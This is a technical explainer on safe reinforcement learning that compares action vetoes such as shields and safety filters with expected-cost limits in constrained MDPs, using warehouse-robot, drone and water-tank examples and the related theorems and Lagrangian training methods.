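# Action vetoes and expected-cost limits in safe reinforcement learning

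## What does it mean to constrain a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, the agent shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit the harm an agent does, both while it learns and afterwards. Two approaches account for much of the field. A veto stops or replaces a forbidden action before it reaches the environment. An expected-cost limit allows every action but requires the harm the agent causes to stay, on average, below a stated figure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) still divides the literature this way, into constrained policy optimisation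 and filters on individual actions.

### The warehouse robot

Suppose a company trains a robot to carry boxes around a warehouse. The robot's state at each moment consists of its position and speed, the box on its back, and the positions of nearby people. In each state it picks an action, such as turning left or braking. The result depends partly on chance, because a wheel may slip or a worker may step out of an aisle. Each delivered box earns one point of reward. An episode is one shift, from the first box until the robot returns to its charger, and training takes thousands of episodes.

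The standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. Here $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, the probability of each action. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a box that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, of a box that arrives at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward,

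$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step of the episode and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything chance can do to a robot that follows $\pi$.

This formula does not account for harm, and the way the agent learns makes harm likely. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and some of these will be dangerous. Even after training, when the agent only uses what it has learned, it is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. The harm can be minor, as when the warehouse robot scrapes a shelf that then needs repainting or repair, or serious, as when the robot drives into a person.

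### Why harm gets a number of its own

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every scrape, but someone has to choose its size. If the penalty is half the reward for a box, the robot will take any shortcut that gains one box and causes one scrape. A manager who wants no more than two scrapes per shift cannot work out the right penalty from that limit alone, because the penalty also depends on the layout of the shelves and how much time the shortcuts save.

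*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, tests this approach by running a standard learning algorithm with cost counted as negative reward and varying the weight on cost from 0.1 to 2. The results depended heavily on the weight. With a good weight the method did very well, and on two of the tasks it earned the highest reward of any method that stayed within the safety limit. But finding that weight took slow manual tuning, and the method has no way to set the limit directly.

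A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost and a budget to an MDP. The cost $c(s,a)$ is a non-negative number that records harm at each step separately from reward, and the budget $d$ is the maximum expected total cost of an episode. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) write that a weighted sum of reward and cost needs its weights tuned and does not guarantee that the budget is met, while a constraint keeps the objective separate from safety. Many algorithms that solve a CMDP still penalize each unit of cost, but they adjust the penalty automatically until the cost fits the budget.

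The designer decides what counts as a cost. In *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, some costs are 1 whenever the agent hits an obstacle, breaks a speed limit or leaves its permitted region, while others grow with the size of the breach, such as how far the agent has strayed into a hazardous area. For the robot, a cost of 1 per scrape is enough.

*ROSARL* (2023) questions whether a second signal helps, arguing that a cost function can be as difficult to specify as a reward function and that designers should put the effort into one better reward. It derives a penalty for unsafe states that provably leads to policies that minimise the probability of visiting them. The point about specification seems right. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists ways a hand-written reward goes wrong, such as a missing detail that the agent then exploits, and a hand-written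 cost can go wrong in the same way. But minimising the probability of harm is a different goal from limiting scrapes to two per shift. A company that can tolerate two scrapes has no reason to deliver fewer boxes to reduce them further, and it can set that limit with a budget.

### Two requirements

Let $F$ be the set of failure states, which for the robot are the states in which it has hurt someone. The two requirements are then:

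| | Expected-cost limit | Almost-sure constraint |
|---|---|---|
| In symbols | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$ | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(s_t \notin F \text{ for every } t\right) = 1$ |
| In words | Averaged over episodes, total cost is at most $d$ | With probability one, the agent never enters a failure state |
| In the warehouse | On average, at most two scrapes per shift | No shift in which the robot injures a person |

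A robot that gets through nineteen shifts without a scrape and then scrapes forty times in the twentieth averages two per shift, so if that pattern is typical of its policy, the policy is within budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is explicit about this: its safety condition limits expected accumulated cost and does not guarantee that every actual run stays below $d$. The almost-sure constraint has no average in it, and a good record on Monday buys nothing on Tuesday. (Many papers discount cost in the same way as reward, so that harm late in an episode counts for less. The budget in the table applies to the plain total.)

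Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven versions of the safety constraint and sort them into these two families. They expect the almost-sure family to give more safety and usually less reward. Some versions combine features that the table separates. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, allow a few units of damage but require every run to stay within that allowance. In their smallest example, going left earns reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left as many times as the allowance permits and then goes right, so the agent has to keep count. A warehouse robot allowed two scrapes in each shift would stop taking its tight shortcut after the second.

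The two requirements coincide in one case, when entering a failure state costs 1, everything else costs nothing, and the budget is zero. Non-negative costs can average to zero only if practically all of them are zero, so an expected cost of zero means that failures have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) recommends stating the problem this way whenever the agent must never enter an unsafe state, on the grounds that any positive budget permits some violations and introduces an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk.

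### What makes a failure catastrophic

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines catastrophic actions as those the human overseer considers "unacceptable under any circumstances (even at the start of training)", and contrasts them with actions that are merely sub-optimal. For example, an overseer could tolerate a self-driving car crawling along while it learns, but not hitting a pedestrian, even on the first day.

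Under this definition, the overseer decides what counts as a catastrophe, and Saunders and colleagues deliberately avoid formalising it further. In their experiments on Atari games, where no outcome does real harm, they chose which outcomes to call catastrophic. The same physical event may therefore count as a catastrophe or not, depending on the setting. For example, a scrape along a shelf is a nuisance if the shelf holds cardboard but may well be a catastrophe if it holds solvent drums.

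Because the constraint must hold from the start of training, trial and error without outside help cannot satisfy it, however large the penalty. An agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings learns to avoid an action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized. The company can accept the robot's first few hundred scrapes as part of learning, but it cannot accept an injury.

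### Requirement, enforcement and timing

Safe reinforcement learning methods differ in what they require of the agent, how they enforce the requirement, and when it holds. Expected-cost limits and almost-sure constraints are requirements. A veto is a means of enforcement. It can be a shield, which engineers compute from a model of the environment; a safety filter, which is the control-theory counterpart of a shield; or a blocker, which is a trained classifier with no formal guarantee. Another means of enforcement is to train the agent with a penalty on cost. Designers usually pair vetoes with almost-sure constraints and penalized training with expected-cost limits, but other pairings exist. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that tolerate a small probability of failure, and *SB-TRPO* pursues the almost-sure requirement through a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a cost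 limit of zero.

When a safety guarantee applies can vary independently of what it requires. Wachi and colleagues mark, for each algorithm they survey, whether safety holds during training or only after learning has converged. Algorithms with a cumulative budget mostly guarantee safety only after convergence, and those with a limit on every step typically guarantee it during training too, but there are exceptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) limits the cost of each step but accepts that the agent will break the limit while learning, because it does not know the cost function in advance. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the looser requirement of an expected-cost budget, yet its theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the agent executes during learning stays within that budget. A buyer who hears that a warehouse robot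 is "safe" would therefore need to ask both what limit it must meet and whether that limit holds during training.

### Two traditions and one overworked phrase

CMDPs come from operations research. Safe reinforcement learning papers cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, as the reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, which minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Communication networks were an important application. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* cites work by Lazar and by Hsiao and Lazar that used CMDPs to maximise a network's throughput. Limiting an average makes sense there because a few slow packets do little damage if most are quick.

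Vetoes come instead from control theory and computer science. In supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in 1987, a high-level controller may disable certain actions of the controllers beneath it. Runtime enforcement is a related practice in computer science of monitoring a running system and correcting it before it breaks a rule. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which respond continuously to outside inputs, and Alshiekh, Bloem, Könighofer and others applied them to reinforcement learning in 2018. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related scheme that uses a theorem prover for the checking. Rules in this tradition typically forbid something from ever happening, so a run either breaks the rule or does not.

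Researchers use the phrase "hard constraint" in different ways. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, reserve it for the strongest of three levels of safety, in which the constraint holds at every time step, and they place the expected-total-cost limit in the weakest. Kushwaha and colleagues also call per-step limits hard, but elsewhere they describe the ordinary CMDP as treating its costs as hard constraints. For Krasowski and colleagues, a method with hard guarantees must keep them during training as well as in operation. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses "hard-constraint CMDP" for a problem in which total cost must stay at zero.

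Learning theorists use "soft" and "hard" in yet another sense. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) and *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026), the terms describe how to add up violations over many episodes. An episode well under the limit can make up for one that went over if the constraint is soft, but not if it is hard. In the two 2026 papers, however, even a hard constraint only limits an expected value, so a robot could satisfy it in every episode and still run somebody over.

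*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example closest to the warehouse, a mobile robot. A soft constraint limits the number of crashes per run, while a hard constraint forbids the robot ever to crash into a pedestrian. From here on, "hard constraint" means an almost-sure constraint that keeps the agent out of failure states on every run. This definition doesn't specify whether a method must already satisfy the constraint in the first episode of training.

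## How does a veto on actions work, and what does it guarantee?

To enforce a hard constraint, a veto must block actions that make a later failure unavoidable, as well as those that lead directly to a failure state. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If a worker is standing 1.5 metres ahead, the robot can no longer brake in time. But if it picks a new action every tenth of a second, it travels only about 20 centimetres between choices, so no action causes an immediate collision. A veto that looks only one step ahead would therefore approve every action until the robot was about to hit the worker. To prevent the collision, the veto had to intervene while the robot still had at least 2 metres to stop.

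Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, make the same point with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when no sensor could yet detect a fall. A veto must therefore keep the agent out of failure states and out of every state from which it may be too late to avoid them. The remaining states form the safe set, or winning region, from which the agent can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does. Computing this set is most of the work of building a shield.

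### Building a shield for a drone

Könighofer and colleagues work through the construction for a drone delivering a package in a city. They divide the map into a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, where some cells are buildings. Wind from the southwest can turn a move north or east into a move northeast.

The engineers first write a specification, here that the drone never enters a building. They usually write it in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A specification suits a shield if every breach happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterwards. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" does not suit a shield, because no finite stretch of flight proves that the drone will never arrive. A shield can still help by keeping the drone out of states that make arrival impossible, such as running out of battery halfway.

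Engineers next build a model of the environment, which needs only the features that matter for safety, such as the drone's position and the wind. It can leave out the temperature and the delivery address. Because the model is smaller, they can often compute a shield even when the task is far too large for them to compute the best policy. In the drone's model, flying north from cell 4A leads to cell 4B with probability $p$ and into the building at 5B with probability $1-p$.

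The engineers then turn the model into a game by dropping the probabilities and treating the wind as an opponent who picks whichever possible outcome is worst for the drone. If the drone flies north from 3A, for instance, the opponent can put it in 3B or 4B. Könighofer and colleagues warn that this view may be overly conservative because it doesn't distinguish likely events from improbable ones. But the probabilities would make no difference for an almost-sure constraint, which requires the probability of failure to be zero. If a gust has any chance of causing a crash, a policy that relies on the gust not coming has a positive probability of failure and so violates the constraint.

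The last step works backwards from the crashes. Let $D_0$ be the set of failure states, and repeat

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{every action in } s \text{ has a possible outcome in } D_k \,\}$$

until a pass adds nothing new. In the drone's grid, $D_0$ contains the buildings at 5A and 5B. In the part of the game that Könighofer and colleagues work out, a drone in 4A can fly north or east. North can end in 5B if the wind catches it. East ends in 5A, or in 5B with the wind. The algorithm therefore marks 4A as dangerous, even though a drone there has hit nothing yet and could well get away to 4B. A single move that kept clear of the buildings in any wind would have been enough to leave 4A unmarked.

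The next pass marks cells from which every move can end in a cell already marked. From 3A, for example, both north and east can drift into 4B, so 3A is marked once 4B has been. After three passes, the algorithm has found the cells from which the wind can force a crash within three steps. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

The unmarked states are the safe set, $W$. In each of them the shield allows the actions

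$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : \text{every possible outcome of } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } W \,\}.$$

Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, because a further pass would have moved any state without one into the dangerous set. An agent that starts in $W$ and takes only allowed actions stays in $W$ and always has a next move.

### Rules with a memory

Some rules depend on the past as well as the present. Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield for a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay put for at least three seconds after opening or closing, so the state has to record how long ago it last moved. Combining the rules with the model of the tank gives a game with 602 states.

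The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate, with no outflow, add 6 litres, which would take the tank from 93 litres to an acceptable 99, but from 94 to an unacceptable 100. Three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Both limits come from the backward computation and were not written into the specification.

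### Why the shield forbids no more than it must

A shield that kept the drone on the ground would be safe but useless, so Alshiekh and colleagues also require minimum interference, which later papers call permissiveness. This means the shield may forbid an action only if the action could endanger safety. They prove that their construction meets this requirement.

If the shield forbids an action, the opponent in the game can force a violation after it in a finite number of steps, using only outcomes that the model allows. At least one environment consistent with the model and with everything the agent has seen so far gives all of those outcomes positive probability. In that environment, the forbidden action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does next. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe in an environment that the engineers have not ruled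 out.

How much a shield must block depends on its model. If the warehouse model records that somebody is in an aisle but not where, the shield has to close the whole aisle. With a finer model, the shield would let the robot through on the far side, but that model has more states. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle models with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a software library that computes shields from a model and plugs them into standard training code. The library lists every state explicitly, which they say limits it to small state spaces.

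For systems with continuous variables, such as position and speed, control engineers usually build a safety filter instead. Some filters slow the system smoothly as it nears the edge of a known safe set. Others simulate the proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, and allow the action only if the simulation ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. A third group computes the largest possible safe set directly, much as the drone's shield does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that this exact computation does not scale beyond about six continuous dimensions.

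### Before or after the agent chooses

A veto can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions and the agent picks one. In post-shielding, the agent picks freely, and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action that the agent currently values most.

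The two differ in how easily the agent can learn which of its actions earned a reward, a problem known as credit assignment. Pre-shielding doesn't make credit assignment harder, because the environment always executes the action the agent chose. The agent is in effect training in an MDP without the unsafe actions. However, the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions. Common algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning have versions that do, but others don't.

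Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. The trouble comes when the robot proposes full speed, the shield brakes instead, and a reward of zero arrives. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting that reward to braking, the action that actually took place. This leaves open what the robot should learn about full speed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers:

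- Give the proposed action a punishment. The agent learns that full speed was a bad idea here without anybody getting hurt.
- Give the proposed action the same reward as its replacement. The agent learns that proposing full speed here is worth exactly as much as braking, and may go on proposing it.

The shield has to stay on after training with either answer. The first makes unsafe proposals less attractive but doesn't guarantee that they disappear. Under the second, the best policy can include unsafe proposals, since the shield always replaces them with safe actions.

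Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions from one step. In a grid world where a robot had to visit two regions while dodging a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not punished for unsafe ones found the best route. The other shielded agents settled on worse routes.

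In their other experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues compare shielded agents with unshielded ones. A simulated car learned to drive around a block with a shield whose only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, which neither raised nor lowered the score. In the water tank, both agents found the best policy, but the shielded one found it much sooner. These are small problems, and every shield with a reported computation time took two seconds or less to compute. Pranger and Könighofer find a similar pattern in a grid world with a patrolling adversary, where the unshielded agent kept getting caught throughout training.

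### When many proposals become one action

Credit assignment is harder when actions are continuous and a filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the filter limits a robot to 0.5 metres per second near people. Proposals of 0.6 and 2 metres per second both become 0.5 and get the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward that 0.6 was closer to the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

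It matters because many algorithms improve a policy by estimating which small change of action would raise the expected return. Beyond the edge of the safe set, moving towards the edge or away from it has no effect, so the estimated return is flat in that direction. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor whose policy gets stuck among the unsafe actions. Even after the filter corrects the policy's proposal, the result is not the best safe action.

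The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the executed one:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)) - w\,\lVert a - \phi(s,a) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the filter executes and $w$ sets the size of the penalty. In principle this costs nothing at the optimum, because an agent that proposes the safe action itself never pays. But an agent that is still exploring adds random variation to its actions, and near the edge some of them will cross it, so the penalty can push the agent further back than safety requires. With one standard algorithm, Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties clearly helped in balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, where the safe thing to do is also the useful thing. They slightly hurt in a navigation task where the shortest route passes close to obstacles.

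Another approach builds the filter into the policy and computes how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. The flat direction then appears in that calculation instead. With a deterministic policy, this version did worse than the plain filter on three of four tasks. After corrections, it matched or beat the plain filter with penalties but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

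### The theorem of Oh and colleagues

Oh and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a filter doesn't make the final policy worse. Many researchers have assumed that it does, because of difficulties like these.

They begin with a safety-critical MDP, in which the agent maximises expected discounted reward over an endless run, subject to the almost-sure constraint of never entering the failure set $F$. Let $W$ again be the largest safe set and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ the actions whose every possible outcome lies in it. A perfect filter is a function $\phi$ that takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute, with two properties for every state in $W$:

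1. Whatever the agent proposes, $\phi(s,a)$ is in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.
2. If the proposed action is already in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, then $\phi(s,a) = a$.

The first property makes the filter safe and the second makes it least restrictive. The filtered MDP is the agent's environment with the filter in place, and the agent does not need to know that the filter exists. When the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$, it receives the reward $r(s,\phi(s,a))$ and moves to a next state $s'$ according to $P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a))$.

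The first of the theorem's three claims is that the agent stays safe while it learns. Every episode starts in $W$. Whatever the agent proposes, the filter executes an action whose every possible outcome is in $W$, so the next state is also in $W$, and so is every state after it. This argument does not depend on the agent's policy. The agent never leaves the safe set, even if it is untrained, changes its policy after every step, or proposes whichever action looks most likely to cause a crash. A veto can therefore satisfy a constraint from the first episode of training.

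The second claim is about convergence. If the environment, rewards and filter do not change over time, the filtered MDP is just another MDP. An algorithm that provably converges on every MDP with bounded rewards therefore converges on this one, as long as its usual conditions hold, such as enough exploration. Alshiekh and colleagues had already made this argument for shields. They add that the agent may need to see the shield's internal state, such as how long ago the valve moved, because otherwise the same situation could lead to different results for no reason the agent can see.

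The third claim is that the best filtered policy does as well as the best safe policy. Suppose the robot is near a worker and has three possible actions, and only the reward of the next step matters:

| Proposed action | Reward without filter | Safe? | Executed action | Reward with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | No | Brake | 0 |
| Walking pace | 6 | Yes | Walking pace | 6 |
| Brake | 0 | Yes | Brake | 0 |

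The best proposal under the filter earns 6, the same as the best safe action. The filter replaces full speed with a poor alternative, but the lost reward isn't permanent because the robot can learn to propose walking pace itself.

The general proof applies the same reasoning to every state. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected return from state $s$. In the filtered MDP it satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A}\left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\right] \right\}.$$

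As $a$ runs through all the actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones. The first property of the filter keeps unsafe actions out, and the second ensures that no safe action is missing. The equation is therefore the same as

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, a\right] \right\},$$

which describes the best safe policy in the original problem. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the two optimal returns are equal in every state of $W$. A policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered MDP is also, once the filter has corrected its actions, within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

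"No loss of performance" here means no loss compared with the best *safe* policy. In the table, the robot gives up the 10 it could have earned at full speed, as it would under any method that satisfied the hard constraint.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) extends the result to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are restricted to safe policies.

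### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee holds only if a safe set exists and every episode starts in it. Oh and colleagues also prove that from any state outside this set, no fixed policy can avoid failure with probability one. For example, the filter cannot prevent a collision if someone switches the robot on while it is already rolling towards a worker with too little room to brake.

The environment and rewards must also stay the same over time. A warehouse whose floor gets slippery in winter breaks this assumption unless the model already allows for slippery floors.

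The convergence argument also requires the filter to stay fixed. One replacement rule that Pranger and Könighofer suggest is to execute the safe action with the highest estimated value. That estimate changes as the agent learns, so the filter changes too, and the argument no longer applies directly. Safety is unaffected, since every replacement is still a safe action. Some convergence results do allow the veto to change. *RECREG* (2026), for example, proves that a form of Q-learning converges with probability one while the set of actions the shield classifies as safe is still changing, provided that, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

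The largest assumption is that the filter is perfect. If the filter in the table also blocked walking pace, the robot would still be safe, but its highest possible reward would fall from 6 to 0. If the filter allowed full speed even once, the safety claim would fail. To avoid both errors, the engineers need to know exactly where the safe set ends.

The theorem also requires the same filter to stay in place after training. Suppose braking is the best safe action in some state, and the filter replaces full speed with braking. Proposing either action then earns the same reward, so a perfectly trained robot may propose full speed, and without the filter it may drive into someone.

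Adding a filter only after training is a different matter, and a less favourable one. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy unaware of its filter kept attempting unsafe actions and triggering corrections, so that the system jerked back and forth. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a bound on the return that such a late filter can cost:

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi) - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta}.$$

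Here $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the same policy with the filter. $A_{\max}$ is the most that one action can gain or lose compared with the policy's average, and $\delta$ measures how far the filter shifts the action probabilities. The bound is weak when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $A_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it allows a loss of 1,400, although an agent earning a reward of 1 at every step would collect a discounted total of only 100.

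### Learning speed and imperfect filters

The theorem establishes what the agent eventually learns, but Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work. A veto could speed learning up or slow it down. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent kept away from failures spends more of its training on useful states, which helps most when rewards are rare. In their first drone demonstration, the shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time. But they also warn that overwriting actions can slow exploration, and that experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent generalise. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, a filter clearly sped up learning on one task and made less difference on the other.

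The theorem's guarantees do not apply to imperfect filters, which are the only kind available for many large systems. Oh and colleagues used neural networks to approximate the safe set because their simulated car produces 40 or more measurements at each step. *FAITH* (2026) trains the filter alongside the policy. In line with the theorem, it leaves safety to the filter and keeps it out of the policy's reward. But its equivalence result also assumes a perfect filter, and early in training a learned filter can be as poorly trained as the agent it is supposed to correct.

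## How do expected-cost methods work, and what do they guarantee?

An expected-cost method needs only a measurement of harm, whereas building a veto requires engineers to know where the safe set ends. If a sensor on the warehouse robot registers scrapes, engineers can train the robot toward an average of two per shift without modeling the shelves or overruling any of its actions.

The algorithm tries to solve the constrained MDP,

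$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode under policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the budget. A problem can have several costs with a budget for each, but one is enough to show how the methods work.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Suppose the robot makes 40 trips per shift and chooses between a narrow aisle and a wide one on each trip. The narrow aisle is quicker, but the robot scrapes a shelf on one in five trips through it.

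| Aisle | Reward per trip | Scrapes per trip | Reward per shift | Scrapes per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always narrow | 3 | 0.2 | 120 | 8 |
| Always wide | 2 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The budget is two scrapes per shift, which the robot exceeds if it always takes the narrow aisle and doesn't use at all if it always takes the wide one. If it picks the narrow aisle with probability one quarter, then on average it makes ten narrow trips per shift, scrapes twice and earns 90. If the robot's state doesn't include how many trips it has made, no deterministic policy within the budget earns more than 80, so the best policy has to randomise. (With a trip counter, it could take the narrow aisle on the first ten trips.) The budget creates this need for randomness, since an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

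### The linear program

For any finite constrained MDP, the best policy is the solution of a linear program. This requires describing a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. For discounted totals, the occupancy measure is

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The values of $x$ add up to 1. Expected reward is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and expected cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $x$, although neither is linear in the policy. Up to the scaling of the budget, Kushwaha and colleagues write the problem as

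$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d, \\
& \sum_a x(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{u,b} x(u,b)\, P(s \mid u,b) + (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s) \quad \text{for every } s,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $u$ and $b$ run over the states and actions that could have come just before. The last line is a flow constraint: every visit to a state must come either from an episode that starts there or from a move into it. Without it, the program could place the robot at the delivery bay all day without its ever driving there. The solution gives the policy directly, as $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. For plain totals over a fixed number of steps, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses a separate set of frequencies for each step, with flow constraints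 that link each step to the next.

The program also shows where the randomness comes from. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the occupancies satisfying the flow constraints form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has a maximum at a corner. The budget cuts through the polytope and creates new corners partway along its edges, where two deterministic policies mix. A corner of a linear program has at most as many positive variables as there are constraints, here one per state plus one for the budget, so with a single budget some best policy randomises in at most one state.

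Computers solve such programs quickly when there are moderate numbers of states and actions. But the program needs a variable for every state-action pair, and the engineers must know the transition probabilities. A robot that steers by camera has far too many states, and nobody knows its transition probabilities exactly.

### Putting a price on cost

Most expected-cost methods therefore use the Lagrangian,

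$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. When $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$, which any standard algorithm can do.

What remains is to find the price. Let $g(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, which mathematicians call the dual function. A policy within the budget has $J_C(\pi) - d \le 0$, so the price term can only add to its return. It follows that $g(\lambda)$ is never lower than the best return within the budget, and the natural choice is the price that brings $g$ down as far as possible. When the best policy at a given price is unique, the slope of $g$ there is $d - J_C(\pi_\lambda)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is that policy. Moving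 down the slope gives the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

with step size $\eta$. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its return and its cost $J_C$.
2. Improve the policy on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$.
3. Move $\lambda$ by the step size times the amount by which cost exceeds budget.

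Suppose the budget is 25, the measured cost is 60, the step size is 0.01 and $\lambda$ is currently 1. Then $\lambda$ rises by $0.01 \times (60 - 25) = 0.35$, to 1.35. If the next batch costs 40, $\lambda$ rises by another 0.15, to 1.50. If the one after that costs 20, $\lambda$ falls by only 0.05, so it would take seven such batches to undo the increase from the batch that cost 60. Because $\lambda$ cannot fall below zero, the agent incurs no penalty once the budget no longer binds, and is never rewarded for causing harm.

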